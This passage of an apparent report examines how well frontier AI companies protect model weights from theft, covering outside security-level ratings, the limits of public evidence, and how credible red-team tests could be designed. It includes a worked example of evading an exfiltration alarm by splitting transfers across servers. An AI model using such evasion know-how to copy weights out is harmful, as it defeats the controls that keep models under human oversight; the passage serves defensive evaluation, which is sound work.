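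No outside rater in the table puts a company at SL4. Anthropic complained about the reviewers' access, but it conceded in its August statement that a capable state could probably get through its security.

Whether Anthropic fully meets SL3 is still disputed. Anthropic says it meets its own ASL-3 standard, which may be true even if Rosen is right, because ASL-3 requires less protection against insiders than SL3 does. If Anthropic's safeguards are not designed to stop sophisticated insiders, it falls short of SL3 by its own description, even if it keeps criminals out.

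The evidence about OpenAI is thinner because the company has made no comparable public admission. It comes only from the two unnamed people, Rosen's statement and the Hacktron break-in. The December ratings don't cover Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic is the easiest company to criticize because it has published the most about its weaknesses, but that doesn't show that it is the least secure.

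The agreement among outsiders is also less impressive than it looks in the table. The outsiders used the same scale and may have relied on some of the same people. RAND never set up a procedure for awarding a level, so two careful reviewers could rate the same company differently. One might count how many SL3 measures it has installed, and the other might ask whether a criminal group could still steal the weights.

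The ratings rose by less than one level in the 19 months between Thiergart's talk and the newspaper's report. The companies may have improved more than this suggests. If reviewers judge defenses by whether they would stop current attackers, a company has to improve just to keep its rating, because AI has made attackers better. Dean's forecast that his fictional company would be at level 3 for weights in December 2026 was nearly right. He forecast that it would reach level 4 by August 2027.

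### What outsiders can and cannot see

Outsiders can read a company's policies, count its job ads, find out which cloud providers run its models and study the incidents that become public. This evidence is better at revealing weaknesses than at proving strength, because a year without news of a theft may mean that the defenses worked, that no serious attacker tried or that a theft went unnoticed.

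Only people inside a company can see several of the most important facts, including how many people and programs can read the weights, how many copies exist, whether the limit on outgoing data holds when someone tries to break it, and how quickly the security team reacts to an alarm. Even insiders can be wrong about these. In July 2026, Anthropic found that some of its test environments had internet connections it had not known about. A company's inventory would also omit any copy of the weights that staff had forgotten.

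Companies have good reasons to keep some of this secret. Suppose a company announces that an alarm goes off when any server sends out more than 10 gigabytes in a day. A thief who controls 25 servers could then send 9 gigabytes a day from each and copy a one-terabyte model in four and a half days without setting off the alarm. Without the announcement, the thief would have to guess the limit, and guessing too high might expose the theft.

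But secrecy should not be the main defense, because a state may learn the details from an employee or a supplier. Secrecy is also convenient for a company with weak security, because readers can't tell from a blacked-out page whether the defense is excellent or missing.

A company can avoid much of this problem by publishing results instead of designs. An attacker learns little from reading that a team with a certain budget spent six months trying to steal a test file and failed. The company can still keep its alarm threshold and network layout secret.

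### What a credible test would involve

Nobody can prove directly that a company would stop the best state attackers. One forum commenter proposed in 2025 that a top-priority state operation should have at most a 10 to 20 percent chance of success. To be 95 percent confident that the chance is below 10 percent, testers would have to fail in 29 independent attempts in a row, since 0.9^29 is just under 5 percent. For a limit of 20 percent, they would have to fail 14 times in a row.

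| Attacker to imitate | Budget per attempt, up to | Cost of 29 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal syndicate (OC3) | $1 million | $29 million |
| Standard state operation (OC4) | $10 million | $290 million |
| Top-priority state operation (OC5) | $1 billion | $29 billion |

A large AI company could afford the attempts in the first row and perhaps those in the second, but each attempt in the second would take about a year, during which the company's systems would change. The attempts in the third row are not feasible. After a successful attempt, the company would also fix the flaw it exposed, so the testers would have to restart their count.

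A more practical test gives the testers what a state would probably obtain anyway, such as an employee's login, control of one internal machine or a week inside a data center with a technician's pass. The testers then try to reach the weights from there. This saves the time and money a real attacker would spend getting in, and it tests the inner defenses that Hacktron's break-in did not reach.

The target should be a file of random numbers as large as a real model and stored and protected in the same way, so that nothing dangerous leaks if the testers succeed. They should have to move the whole file out of the building, because an alarm that goes off after the last byte has left is useless. The reported result should compare how long the testers needed to copy the file with how long the defenders needed to notice and stop them.

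Testers also need to check whether the layers of defense are independent. SL4 calls for four layers. If an attacker has a 30 percent chance of defeating each one, and the layers share no weakness, the chance of defeating all four is less than 1 percent (0.3^4). If all four run on software with the same flaw, the chance is still 30 percent. Testers can check for shared flaws by switching off one layer at a time and attacking the rest. A list of installed controls would not reveal them.

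Outsiders should then see what starting access the testers had, how much time and money they spent, how far they got, and whether the company has fixed the serious problems they found. The testers should decide the wording of this summary, because a company that can edit it can describe a failure as an "area for improvement". Another team should repeat the test after large changes, such as the opening of a new data center.

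It's unclear who could do this work. The government agencies that Nevo wants to run quarterly tests have the most experience with attacks of this kind, but their findings would probably be classified, so the public might learn only that a test had taken place. Commercial testers could publish more, but few can imitate a state attacker.

The evaluators who received employee-like access to Anthropic in 2026 might be able to answer some simpler questions, such as how many accounts can read the weights or whether the company has fixed a problem it says it fixed. They can do this only if their agreements let them look at security, and their main expertise is in what AI models can do and how they behave. METR's published review of the August risk report covered the section on automated research, not the theft of weights. Confirming that a model can automate research shows that it is worth stealing,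 but someone else still has to test the company's security by trying to steal it.
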